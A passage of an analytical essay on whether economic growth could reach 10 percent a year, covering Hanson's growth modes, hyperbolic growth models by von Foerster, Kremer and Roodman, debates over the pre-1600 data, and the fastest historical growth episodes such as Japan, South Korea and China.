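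Alternatively, something may limit growth however good the new technology is. Jones emphasises "weak links", tasks that improve slowly and limit the value of everything else. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had available in the 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Suppose a firm spends 5 percent of its budget on calculation and has no use for more of it. Free and instant calculation would cut the firm's costs by 5 percent, and further improvements in computers would save it nothing more.

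In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply growth accounting to individual tasks in important American sectors. They find that, within a task, machine productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than human productivity. Automation therefore raises productivity mainly by moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster. The tasks that people still do continue to hold back overall productivity growth.

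If inventions have merely been replacing one another, a technology much more powerful than its predecessors could lift growth as soon as businesses adopted it. If weak links are the problem instead, growth would rise only gradually until machines could do nearly all the remaining tasks.

There have been too few comparable technologies for history to settle the matter, but the record does count against a fixed ceiling of 2 percent. American output per hour grew by nearly 3 percent a year for a quarter of a century after the Second World War, and again for almost a decade from 1995. Steady growth in output per person also hides large changes in its sources. TFP grew more than three times as fast between 1905 and 1927 as it had before 1890, so the earlier growth must have relied much more on extra capital and labour. It seems at least partly luck that these changes roughly cancelled out.

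### Could official figures hide much faster growth?

Errors in measured inflation cause errors in measured growth. If statisticians record inflation of 3 percent when it was really 2 percent after accounting for better products, they understate growth by about 1 percentage point.

New products cause the worst errors. Suppose an oil lamp gives ten times as much light per penny as a candle. If a statistician tracks the price of candles until lamps replace them, and then tracks the price of lamps, he or she will miss the 90 percent fall in the price of light.

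Nordhaus (1996), in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality*, measured the size of this error for lighting. He chose lighting because people still want the same thing from it, illumination, while the equipment has changed completely. He estimated the efficiency of successive kinds of lighting and used these estimates to build a price index for light itself, going back to Babylonian times. Compared with this index, conventional price indexes understate the growth of lighting output since the start of the nineteenth century by a factor of between 900 and 1,600.

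Our World in Data's *The productivity of labor in producing light* (2018) reproduces Nordhaus's series, which runs from 1800 to 1992. Over those 192 years, a factor of 900 equals 3.6 percent a year and a factor of 1,600 equals 3.9 percent. For this one service, the missing growth was larger than the growth rate of the whole economy.

But lighting is only a small part of spending, and an error in one good's price affects measured total growth in proportion to that good's share of spending. If lighting made up 1 percent of spending, the error would understate economic growth by about 0.04 percentage points a year. For growth to be understated by a full point, more than a quarter of all spending would have to be measured as badly as lighting, and for nearly 4 points, all of it would.

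Measured growth rates could quite possibly be off by around one percentage point a year. DeLong's nearly fourfold allowance for new kinds of goods since 1800 comes to about 0.7 points a year. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable*, considers an error of one point. Measured American output per person had risen about tenfold in the previous 125 years, and an extra point of growth each year would make that increase more than thirtyfold.

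We can test larger errors by working backwards from today's output of roughly 90,000 dollars per person. If growth since 1900 had really been 3 percent a year instead of 2, output per person in 1900 would have been about 2,200 dollars in today's prices, which is very little but enough to live on. If growth had been 5 percent, it would have been about 200 dollars, too little to buy enough food. An error of three points therefore can't have lasted for the whole period, though this test doesn't exclude one that lasted a decade or so.

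A constant error also can't explain why growth speeds up or slows down, so mismeasurement could account for a slowdown only if the statistics had begun to miss more than before. Crafts considers this possibility for Britain after 2007 and concludes that most of the slowdown was real. Recent changes in official methods have made only a modest difference. When Britain's statistics office adopted a new way of measuring hours worked in November 2026, its estimate of annual productivity growth from 1997 to 2024 rose from 1.1 to 1.3 percent.

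## What did Robin Hanson estimate?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, estimated that the world economy has gone through three growth modes, long periods in which world product grows at a roughly constant exponential rate. World product doubled every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting and gathering, and every 909 years while they lived by farming. His preferred estimate for the industrial mode is that it will eventually double every 6.3 years, or grow 11.6 percent a year. On this estimate, the present economy is already heading toward 10 percent annual growth.

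The estimates come from Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which he kept revising until December 2000. The fitted values and forecast dates in the next four subsections are from the May 2000 revision unless another date is given.

### Two million years in 54 points

David Roodman, writing for Open Philanthropy, credits Hanson with being the first to study output over such a long span. Earlier researchers had mostly modelled population. Hanson started with DeLong's series for world product, which relies on population figures and an assumed link between population growth and income. For dates before 10,000 BC, he replaced DeLong's population figures, which were speculations from a single 1960 article, with two newer estimates: about 10,000 people in 2 million BC and about half a million around 750,000 BC. He measured world product by the number of people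 it could support at a subsistence income.

The series has 54 points, but the hunting mode depends on very few of them. Growth from 10,000 people to half a million takes 5.6 doublings, or one every 220,000 years. Growth from there to about 4 million people in 10,000 BC takes three more, or one every 250,000 years. These similar rates fit steady growth, but so few points can't show what happened in between. The genetic study Hanson relied on found only that exponential growth could not be rejected.

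The farming mode is based on more data, but much of it comes from the atlas by McEvedy and Jones, who chose their figure for the year 1 partly because it fitted an exponential curve.

### Adding the modes or blending them

Hanson first modelled world product as a sum of exponentials, each with its own fixed doubling time. A fast-growing term can start as a tiny sector of the economy, barely affect the total for centuries, and eventually outweigh the rest. Hanson chose the terms that minimised the squared errors in the logarithm of world product.

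To fit the data with a plain sum, Hanson needed four exponential terms, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. With three terms, the fit was visibly much worse. The 58-year term is the largest from 1730 to 1903, and Hanson found it hard to interpret. It seems to be there only because a plain sum switches from farming to industry too abruptly to match the data.

He therefore tried joining the modes with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula, which economists normally use to describe how easily one input replaces another:

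> C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

Here x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one. If a is 1, the formula is a plain sum. If a is very large, C is close to whichever of the two is larger, so the economy switches suddenly. If a is small and positive, both modes affect growth for a long time and the transition is gradual. Applying the formula twice joins three modes. This is the fit that Hanson prefers:

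| Mode | Doubling time | Growth per year | Largest mode from | Faster than previous mode | Increase in world product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 0.0003% | 2,000,000 BC | – | 480 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08% | 4856 BC | 246 times | 190 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 11.6% | AD 2020 | 144 times | over 580 times so far |

The abstract of the final version of Hanson (2000) summarizes the last two columns by saying that each mode grew a hundred times faster than its predecessor and increased world product by a factor of a few hundred. The speed-up is a ratio of doubling times, such as 909 divided by 6.3. The increase is the ratio of world product at the end of a mode to what the earlier modes alone would have produced by then.

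For the transition to farming, a is 2.4, so farming mostly replaced hunting. Hanson finds this reasonable because the two competed for land and labour. For the transition to industry, a is only 0.094, so the old and new modes helped each other. For example, better farming freed workers for industry, and industry supplied farmers with better tools. But the names can't be taken literally, because if industry overtakes farming only in 2020, a good part of the modern economy outside agriculture still belongs to the "farming" mode.

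Hanson looked for the new mode in activities that were growing at about the new mode's rate before the whole economy was. The number of scientific journals has doubled every 15 years since about 1750, when world product took around a century to double. The number of American engineers doubled every 10 years. He concluded, "though only weakly", that the new mode might consist of specialists creating and spreading scientific knowledge.

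The two fits match the past about equally well. Each has eight adjustable numbers, and the average error is 1.8 percent for the sum and 1.7 percent for the CES version. These are probably percentages of the logarithm of world product, since the series itself differs from any smooth curve by much more. For a world product of 300 million subsistence incomes, an error of 1.8 percent in the logarithm means output is off by about 40 percent. Hanson also judged the fits partly by eye. One commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* complains that Hanson, like most others in this literature, never systematically addressed how to measure the quality of a fit.

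### Is the industrial mode heading for 10 percent?

The two versions fit the past equally well but give different forecasts. In the sum, the fastest term doubles every 15 years, so growth levels off at 4.7 percent a year. In the CES version, growth keeps rising towards 11.6 percent. Hanson estimated a doubling time of 6.3 years, but the doubling time he saw around him was about 15 years. He explains the gap by saying that the world is in the middle of a long, slow transition.

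His formula allows a test that he did not make himself. It implies that

> growth = s × (growth of new mode) + (1 − s) × (growth of old mode)

where s = yᵃ / (xᵃ + yᵃ). When the modes are equal in size, which the fit dates to 2020, s is one half and growth is the average of the two rates. With continuous compounding these are 11.0 and 0.08 percent, and their average is 5.5 percent. For the whole period from 2000 to 2019, the formula gives average growth of 5.4 percent a year, which would have made world product 2.7 times as large.

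World product in fact only doubled in those years, growing by about 3.7 percent a year. The comparison is slightly unfair to Hanson, because DeLong's preferred series includes an allowance for new kinds of goods that adds about 0.7 points a year to modern growth. Adding the same allowance raises the actual figure to 4.4 percent, still a full point below the CES fit but much closer to the sum's 4.7 percent.

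Even if the CES fit were right, growth would be 8 percent in 2100 and would not reach 10 percent until around 2200. The fit describes world product, whose growth includes population growth and catch-up growth in poorer countries, so output per person in the frontier economies could grow more slowly.

Hanson tested both fits by using only the data up to 1900 to forecast the next hundred years. In DeLong's series, world product grew 37-fold between 1900 and 2000. The sum forecast a 35-fold increase. The CES version, which Hanson preferred, did worse, forecasting a 22-fold increase because with the shorter data it dated the takeover by industry to 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time hardly changed, from 6.3 to 6.4 years, and Hanson concluded that the method is better at estimating growth rates than dates. But this stability doesn't show that the estimate is correct,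 since the world economy has never grown nearly that fast.

### A fourth mode that doubles in weeks

Hanson then asked what another transition would look like if it resembled the earlier ones. To estimate the new doubling time, he divided 6.3 years by each past speed-up, which gave 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. Two of the speed-ups are in the table, and the third comes from biology. The largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years from 550 million BC, and growth in the hunting era was about 150 times faster. Hanson admits that brain growth is not obviously growth in world product.

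The sum gives a much wider range because its 58-year term counts as a mode, which adds two smaller speed-ups. The next doubling time could then be 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. Doubling every 4 years, the slowest of these, means growth of 19 percent a year.

To estimate the date, he assumed that the industrial mode would increase world product by as many doublings as an earlier mode had. The CES version gives 1976 or 1996, both already past when he wrote, or 2072 if industry lasts for as many doublings as brain growth did. Counting only the doublings of the industrial term gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. The sum version gives 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162. He did not attach probabilities to these dates.

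In Hanson's illustration, a growth mode in which the economy doubles every 2.3 weeks first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises that year's growth rate by about 6 percent of its previous level (for example, from 5 percent to 5.3 percent). By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. He expected such growth to reach physical limits within a few decades at most. Even a mode in which the economy doubled every two years would last only forty years if it ended after twenty doublings.

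If the pattern holds, the frontier economies are unlikely to grow at 10 percent a year for decades. The new mode would arrive long before industrial growth had sped up to 10 percent, and growth would pass through 10 percent within a year or two on its way to a much faster rate. Steady growth of 10 percent fits the CES version only if no fourth mode ever comes.

Hanson restated the forecast in 2008 in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He took the current doubling time to be 15 years and the past speed-ups to be between 60-fold and 250-fold, and concluded that the world economy would soon take between a week and a month to double. But dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives three weeks and three months. To get a week to a month, one has to start from a doubling time of 6.3 years, which the article doesn't mention.

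### Growth with machine intelligence

Extrapolation does not explain why growth should jump. In the 2008 article, Hanson argues that improving a single sector such as farming, energy or transport could not cause a jump, because each makes up only a small part of a rich economy. Human labor is the exception, since about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so a machine that could replace most human work might be enough. He thought the most likely way to build such a machine within a century was to scan human brains and copy them in software.

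He had already built a model of such an economy. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts from a standard production formula:

> Y = A × Lᵅ × Kᵝ × Mᵞ

A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, including education. Labour is the sum of human workers and machines that can do the same work. While computers are expensive, nobody builds such machines. Once computers are cheap enough, investors build as many as will pay for themselves. Output then grows steadily at the rate

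> growth = (technology growth + h × population growth + c × fall in computer prices) / (1 − β − c)

where h is the weight in production of work that only humans do, and c is the weight of everything that computers do. The division reflects reinvestment. Part of any extra output goes into more capital and more computers, which raise output again, and this effect is stronger when investors can build more of what production needs.

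Hanson assumes that technology grows 1 percent a year and population 1.5 percent, that β is 0.5, and that computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of 35 percent a year. Without machine intelligence, h is 0.25 and c is 0.02, so growth is (1 + 0.4 + 0.7) / 0.48, or 4.3 percent a year. With machine intelligence, h falls to zero and c rises to 0.27, so growth is (1 + 9.4) / 0.23, or about 45 percent a year, and world product doubles every 18 months.

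If people keep a fifth of their former work, for example because customers want to be served by a human, the doubling time lengthens to 27 months. Hanson doesn't calculate what growth of 10 percent a year would require, but under the formula, machines would need to take over only about a quarter of human work. Growth would also reach 10 percent if machines took over all of it and computer prices fell by little more than 4 percent a year.

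Hanson calls his estimates conservative because technology in the model improves at a fixed rate however large the economy becomes. In a variant where producers learn from experience, reducing the weight of human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 there is no steady growth rate. The variant's results are too sensitive to this weight to be much use for forecasting.

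The main model is less conservative in other respects. It assumes that capital never wears out and that investors can produce any amount of it instantly. Its production formula also implies that cheaper computers keep raising output by the same proportion, however many there already are. If production has weak links of the kind Jones describes, the gains would shrink as the remaining human tasks became the bottleneck. The 45 percent figure is therefore an estimate of what could happen if machines easily replaced workers throughout the economy, and is little evidence of whether they will.

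### Can so few transitions support a forecast?

Hanson's data contain only two transitions, or three if we count the one from brain growth to hunting, and small changes in how we describe them make a large difference to the estimate. Suppose the hunting era's population growth took 200,000 years instead of two million. The hunting economy would then have doubled about every 23,000 years, and the farming economy would have grown only 25 times faster. Applying the same speed-up to the industrial economy's doubling time of 6.3 years gives a next doubling time of three months.

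Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* uses the same three eras to forecast much slower growth. Annual growth was below a hundredth of a percent in the stone age, a fraction of a percent under farming and a single-digit percentage in the industrial age, so the next age should bring double-digit growth. That implies doubling times of years, whereas Hanson's ratios imply weeks.

We can also test the method on the Industrial Revolution. Someone in 1700 with Hanson's figures for hunting and farming would have expected farming to last for 8.9 doublings, as hunting had, and so to end around the year 3200. They would have expected the economy to double every 3.7 years in the next mode of growth. They would have been right that growth could speed up enormously, but wrong about the date by more than a thousand years, and their predicted growth rate would have been several times higher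 than the rate seen so far.

Hanson's forecasts have also changed considerably. When he announced the first results in June 1998, he expected a new growth mode within about 50 years (Hanson 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends*). The machine intelligence paper cites a median forecast from the same year that puts the change around 2025.

| Source | Next doubling time | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement, June 1998 | 1 month to 4 years | within about 50 years |
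| Median forecast, 1998 | 1 to 2 years | around 2025 |
| Preferred fit, May 2000 | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 2067 to 2120 for dates still ahead |
| Abstract, December 2000 | days | within a century |
| IEEE Spectrum, 2008 | a week to a month | by around 2075 |

The 2025 forecast was wrong, because world output is still growing by about 3 percent a year. Hanson had warned that the forecast was very uncertain, and the later dates could still prove correct.

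In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson looked for evidence in archaeology. He argued that if growth modes change as he thinks, growth should have accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was near full speed about 5,000 years ago. Many archaeologists had instead believed that human behaviour changed suddenly around 50,000 years ago. Hanson pointed to newer findings that favoured gradual change, including stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than expected and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later villages.

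These findings count against a sudden revolution, but they are also hard to reconcile with his own fitted model. With the parameter *a* at 2.4, farming's share in determining the growth rate rises from a tenth to nine-tenths in about 2,400 years. That agrees with the "few millennia" he gave in 2008, but not well with an acceleration lasting 95,000 years. Growth that had been speeding up all along, with no separate modes, would also be expected to produce gradual change.

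Hanson does not claim the inference is strong. In May 2000 he wrote that, if one accepts the growth modes and expects the next transition to resemble the old ones, the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century. By December he had changed this to "could see" in the final version, which Karnofsky quotes in *A note on historical economic growth*. In the abstract, the pattern only "weakly" suggests a new mode. In 2008 he thought the magazine's opening, in which he expected a change bigger than the Industrial Revolution, was put "a bit too boldly", since his last draft had said only that such a change may come.

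Hanson defends his extrapolation by arguing that the alternatives are no better supported. Past transitions are among the few concrete guides available, and in the 2008 article he calls it "pretty foolish to ignore the patterns we see", but adds that only fools would confidently expect all of them to continue. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, sees no strong reason why growth modes should follow any regular pattern, but accepts Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable best guess.

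That seems fair for the claim that growth could speed up again, since anyone who ruled this out in 1700 would have been badly wrong. But it is too generous to the doubling times in weeks. Hanson gets these by dividing 6.3 years, a doubling time that the world economy has never reached, by speed-up factors estimated partly from a few prehistoric population figures.

Someone can believe in growth modes without expecting a new one soon. On the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, with the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, one guest says Hanson likes to extrapolate from how little of the economy AI has automated so far. If that trend continued, full automation would take centuries.

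## Does history show jumps, steady acceleration or a single take-off?

Hanson described history as a few long periods of constant growth with jumps between them. Other researchers fit much the same figures with one smooth curve, on which growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. Still others think growth took off only once, around the Industrial Revolution. The evidence for smooth acceleration is good only from about 1600 to the middle of the twentieth century. Data from before 1600 are too weak to show whether growth accelerated smoothly, and after the middle of the twentieth century it stopped accelerating.

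### Growth that rises with size

A simple equation describes an economy that grows faster as it gets bigger:

> growth rate = s × Yᴮ

Y is the size of the economy or the population, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on size. If B is 0, size doesn't affect the growth rate, so growth is exponential. If B is 1, doubling the size doubles the growth rate.

Any B above 0 produces hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. When B is 1, a doubling that takes 100 years is followed by doublings that take 50 years, 25 years and so on. These add up to 200 years, at which point the equation gives an infinite result. In general, the time left until that point is 1 / (B × the current growth rate).

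In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois fitted this equation to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ. They reasoned that crowding slows the growth of most animal populations because the animals compete for food, but that humans can communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might get better at surviving. In their best fit, B was almost exactly 1. World population was roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until Friday 13 November 2026, when the equation implied that it would become infinite.

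That day would also have been von Foerster's 115th birthday, according to the Austrian newspaper Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* explained in 1960 that he did not literally expect infinitely many people.

The formula predicted population well for about three decades. International Business Times' *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that its forecasts for the 1970s and 1980s were closer than many demographers' projections, and that the actual population began to fall below the forecasts around 1993. The formula gives a population of about 2 trillion one month before November 13, 2026. DeGeurin's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) puts the actual population at about 8.3 billion.

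### More people, more ideas

Michael Kremer gave the equation an economic explanation in 1993. Any number of farmers can copy the design of a plough, so one idea can improve technology everywhere. If each person has the same small chance of a useful idea each year, and each idea improves technology by the same percentage, technology grows at a rate proportional to population. In a Malthusian economy, population growth is also proportional to technology growth. More people have more ideas, which support still more people, and B is 1. If ideas get harder to find as technology advances, B is lower but can still be above 0.

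Kremer tested this on population estimates covering a million years. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) reports that he estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.112, for the data up to 1960.

Kremer also compared regions that had no contact with one another. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from Eurasia and Africa. His theory predicts that larger landmasses, which could hold more people, would make faster technological progress. By about 1500, Eurasia and Africa did have the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. This comparison relies much less on guesses about ancient populations, but it involves only a handful of places, which also differed in other ways, such as the crops and animals available to farmers.

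### Roodman's model

Roodman applied the equation to world product and added chance events:

> growth rate = s × Yᴮ + δ + random shock

Here δ is a small constant that allows for decay, such as the loss of knowledge. The shocks have lasting effects, because a plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth.

His preferred data begin in 10,000 BC, with 4 million people living on 400 dollars a year each, or 1.6 billion dollars in total (in 1990 prices), and end in 2019 with 73.6 trillion dollars. Like Kremer, he took most of the older population figures from McEvedy and Jones. The income figures come mainly from Maddison. He then looked for the values of s, B and δ, and the size of the shocks, that made each observation most likely given the one before it.

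B is estimated at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so doubling the world economy raises its growth rate by a little under half. World product in most years lies between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. Starting from 2019, the median simulation reaches infinity in 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. When Roodman raised and lowered the ancient figures to allow for errors, the median date stayed between 2043 and 2050.

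These narrow ranges assume that the model is correct, and Roodman's checks show that it leaves a lot out. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), an account for general readers, Roodman forecasts each observation using only the earlier data. World product in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the forecasts, and all four observations since 1990 were low. A good model should not miss in the same direction several times in a row. The high values suggest that the Industrial Revolution was more of a break with the past than smooth acceleration allows, and the low ones suggest that recent growth has been slower than the model predicts.

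The model also works badly for output per person. When Roodman fitted it to France, which he used to represent the frontier, the median simulation reached infinity by 6600 BC. So even if the curve were a good guide to world product, we could learn little from it about whether output per person in the richest countries could grow by 10 percent a year.

### What can an impossible forecast tell us?

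Roodman does not believe output will become infinite. New ideas take time to spread, and natural resources are limited. In one simulation he added a stock of resources that renews itself slowly and shrinks as production rises. Output took off as before, then used up the resources and collapsed. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. It could grow explosively, most plausibly because of AI, or it could shrink.

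He also argues that theory explains acceleration more easily than steady growth. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to add one unit of each. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. The next generation can invest four times as much, so it adds four units of each, ends up with six of each, and produces 6 × 6 = 36. Output grew fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

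Traditional growth models avoid this result by assuming that technology and the workforce grow at fixed rates, however rich the society becomes. That assumption is hard to defend over thousands of years. But Roodman's alternative assumes that population also keeps responding to output, and that assumption has failed over the last half-century.

### When would growth reach 10 percent?

We can use the simple equation, without the shocks, to see what B = 0.55 would imply from now on. World product is growing at about 3 percent a year. For growth to reach 10 percent, the economy would have to become (10 / 3)^(1 / 0.55), or about nine times, larger. The time this takes is

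> (1 / 0.03 − 1 / 0.10) / 0.55 = 42 years

The same calculation gives the other rows:

| Growth per year | Size of the world economy | Years from now | Years left until infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1 | 0 | 61 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 24 | 36 |
| 10% | 8.9 | 42 | 18 |
| 20% | 31 | 52 | 9 |
| 30% | 66 | 55 | 6 |

By this estimate, world product would become infinite in the late 2080s, about forty years after Roodman's median date. The dates differ because his curve fits the level of world product better than its recent growth. Under the equation, world product would become infinite in 2047 only if it had grown about 6.5 percent in 2019 and were growing almost 9 percent a year now.

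### How good is the evidence before 1600?

In *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, found that Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in an earlier book. When he fitted the growth equation to population before 1700, his range for B was about −0.2 to 0.5, which is consistent with both hyperbolic growth and constant exponential growth.

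The answer can depend on a single uncertain population estimate. If the population was 4 million in 10,000 BC and 500 million in 1600, DeLong's estimate of 170 million for the year 1 implies that growth rose from 0.037 percent a year before that date to 0.067 percent after it. Clark's estimate of 300 million implies that growth fell from 0.043 to 0.032 percent.

In the discussion of Garfinkel's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepts that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are probably too unreliable to use. He thinks this should make us less certain about everything, but that it doesn't favour jumps over smooth acceleration. Growth was still much faster after 1500 than in the ten thousand years before.

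More recent work on population also places the acceleration late. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, uses data from 10,000 BC to 2023. He finds that population at first grew exponentially, at a rate that would double it about every 2,100 years, and that growth then gradually sped up, becoming hyperbolic only around 1700. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev told the Tiroler Tageszeitung that von Foerster's formula fits extraordinarily well from 1600 to about the middle of the twentieth century, a span of only about 350 years.

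### A single change of phase

Garfinkel suspects that those centuries were a transition between two kinds of economy. Farming societies relied on the land for energy, moved goods no faster than wind or horses could carry them, and did almost no organised research. If several such limits disappeared within a few centuries, growth would have sped up for a time and then settled at a higher rate. He points out that modern countries can also grow much faster once they remove an obstacle such as bad government. Some of the population increase after 1500 may be due to the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas, which could happen only once.

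Christiano objects that a long list of causes makes a sudden change harder to explain, because unconnected causes should take effect at different times and produce gradual acceleration. Garfinkel replies that the causes may well be connected, as in the economic historian Robert Allen's account of England. In that account, expanding trade raised wages, high wages made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal made the machines worth running. Garfinkel considers a change of phase and noisy hyperbolic growth about equally plausible.

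*The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé, 2026) also describes a single take-off. It treats history as a series of unlikely steps that people had to complete before growth could spiral upwards, and dates the start of the Industrial Revolution to about 1700. But Naudé assumes there were six steps, so the agreement with Yakovenko's date is weak support.

Roodman replied to Garfinkel that B need not equal 1, as it does in Kremer's theory, because any value above 0 leads to infinity. He accepts that growth may have sped up in bursts, especially as his own model underestimates nineteenth-century growth. But he doubts that this makes another acceleration less likely, since Hanson's model of growth modes is built on bursts and points to an even more sudden acceleration.

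### Why did the acceleration stop?

Kremer's loop depends on higher output leading to more people, but this link broke in the twentieth century. As countries became richer, parents had fewer children and spent more on educating each one. Average births per woman worldwide fell from 5.0 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s, according to United Nations figures that Roodman cites. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since halved.

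World product has followed a similar course. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that world product fell well behind its accelerating trend during the twentieth century and that its growth has slowed over the last 50 years. AI Impacts argues that we should expect a profound slowdown if rising population caused the earlier acceleration. The economist Javier Birchenall makes a similar point in the Tiroler Tageszeitung, saying that von Foerster treated a temporary demographic change as a universal law.

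Roodman answers that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, so the present one may be a pause, even if it lasts a century. Richer societies also spend more on research, so higher output can still lead to more ideas even if it doesn't increase the population.

American history gives this reply only limited support. US population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, yet output per person kept growing at much the same rate. The country also became vastly larger and richer, with far more researchers, but incomes did not rise faster. For growth to accelerate again, something would probably have to replace the extra people, as AI might.

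### Ratios or percentage points?

Davidson's study says world growth has risen from about 0.3 to 3 percent a year, and treats this as some precedent for another tenfold increase, to 30 percent. The economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones, who wrote about weak links) disputes this in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*.

His objection is that the ratio depends on the earlier growth rate, which nobody knows. If it was 0.03 percent, growth rose a hundredfold, and the same argument would make 300 percent growth plausible. If it was zero, the ratio is infinite. In every case growth rose by about 3 percentage points, so history is good evidence that it can rise by about 3 points and no evidence that it can rise by 27.

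The case for 10 percent growth at the frontier also depends on whether acceleration is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. English productivity grew by about 0.2 percent a year after 1600, and output per person in the richest countries now grows by about 2 percent, which is ten times as fast, or 1.8 points faster. Another tenfold increase would bring growth to 20 percent, while another 1.8 points would bring it to less than 4 percent.

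In his reply, Davidson imagines two economists in 1600. One says that growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.03 to 0.3 percent, so 3 percent should not be ruled out. The other says that only an increase of about 0.3 percentage points has any precedent, and that at 3 percent the economy would double in an absurdly short 25 years. The economist who relied on the ratio turned out to be right. To avoid extremely large ratios, Davidson suggests counting only growth rates that lasted for several doublings of world product. He agrees that the ratio is sensitive to the starting rate, and uses it only to argue against dismissing 30 percent out of hand.

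The example succeeds for that limited purpose. But Davidson could choose 1600 because we know what happened next. An economist who in 1960 predicted another tenfold increase would so far have been wrong. Benjamin Jones better summarizes what has happened so far, though neither an increase of 3 points nor a tenfold one is a law of nature.

### What the three readings imply for 10 percent

If growth accelerates with size, world growth should eventually reach 10 percent and keep rising. With B at 0.55, it would go from 8 to 12 percent in less than eight years. Anyone who holds this view also has to treat the last half-century as a pause.

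If growth has risen in jumps, 10 percent a year is possible after a change as fundamental as the arrival of farming or industry. The two or three earlier jumps that Hanson identifies are too few to predict when another would come or how fast growth would be afterwards.

If there was only one take-off, 10 percent growth at the frontier has no precedent. The more reliable part of the record best fits a single take-off, since growth rose for a few centuries and then levelled off. But the fall in birth rates may explain why it levelled off, by limiting the number of people who come up with new ideas, and another source of ideas could remove that limit.

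Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, still thinks the data fit acceleration reasonably well, if ambiguously. In his view, losing this evidence would only somewhat weaken the case for explosive growth, because most growth models predict such growth if machines can do all the work of production and research. That prediction depends on the assumption about machines rather than on the size of the population in the year 1.

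## Has any economy grown by 10 percent a year?

A few economies have raised total output by 9 or 10 percent a year for a decade or more, and according to official figures China did so for almost thirty years. All of them were poor countries catching up with richer ones. None kept output per person growing by 10 percent a year for decades. Frontier economies have grown that fast only in wartime or while recovering from a slump.

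### The fastest long booms

| Economy | Period | Total output, growth per year | Output per person, growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1950–1973 | 9.3% | 8.1% |
| South Korea | 1966–1990 | 8.9% | 7.1% |
| Taiwan | 1966–1990 | 9.0% | 7.0% |
| Singapore | 1966–1990 | 8.9% | 6.8% |
| China | 1978–2007 | 9.5–10% | over 8% |

The Japanese figures are from Maddison. Those for South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore are from *The Tyranny of Numbers* (Young 1994), converted from continuously compounded rates. For growth in China's total output, *China's Productivity Challenge* (Zhu 2024) gives 9.5 percent and *Recent Productivity Trends in China* (Brandt, Litwack and colleagues 2022) gives 10 percent. China's figure per person is from *Understanding China's Growth* (Zhu 2012).

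Growth was a little faster over shorter periods. *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (Pritchett and Summers, 2014) lists 28 episodes since 1950 in which a country's output per person grew by more than 6 percent a year for at least eight years. None reached 10 percent. Trinidad and Tobago had the highest rate, 9.8 percent, during a gas boom. Japan grew by 9.0 percent a year from 1959 to 1970. China grew by 9.7 percent a year between 2000 and 2010, according to its national accounts.

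Parts of these economies grew much faster than the whole. From 1966 to 1990, South Korean manufacturing output rose by about 15 percent a year, and the combined output of mining, power, water and construction rose by 12 percent a year. Outside farming, the country's stock of buildings, machines and vehicles was 22 times as large in 1990 as in 1966. An economy can therefore add factories, housing and power supply at 10 percent a year or more for decades, although South Korea was building things that other countries had already designed.

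### What drove China's growth?

Brandt and colleagues use the growth accounting identity to find that China's TFP grew by 3.0 percent a year from 1980 to 2009. This accounted for 40 percent of the growth in output per worker. The rest came from more capital per worker and better education.

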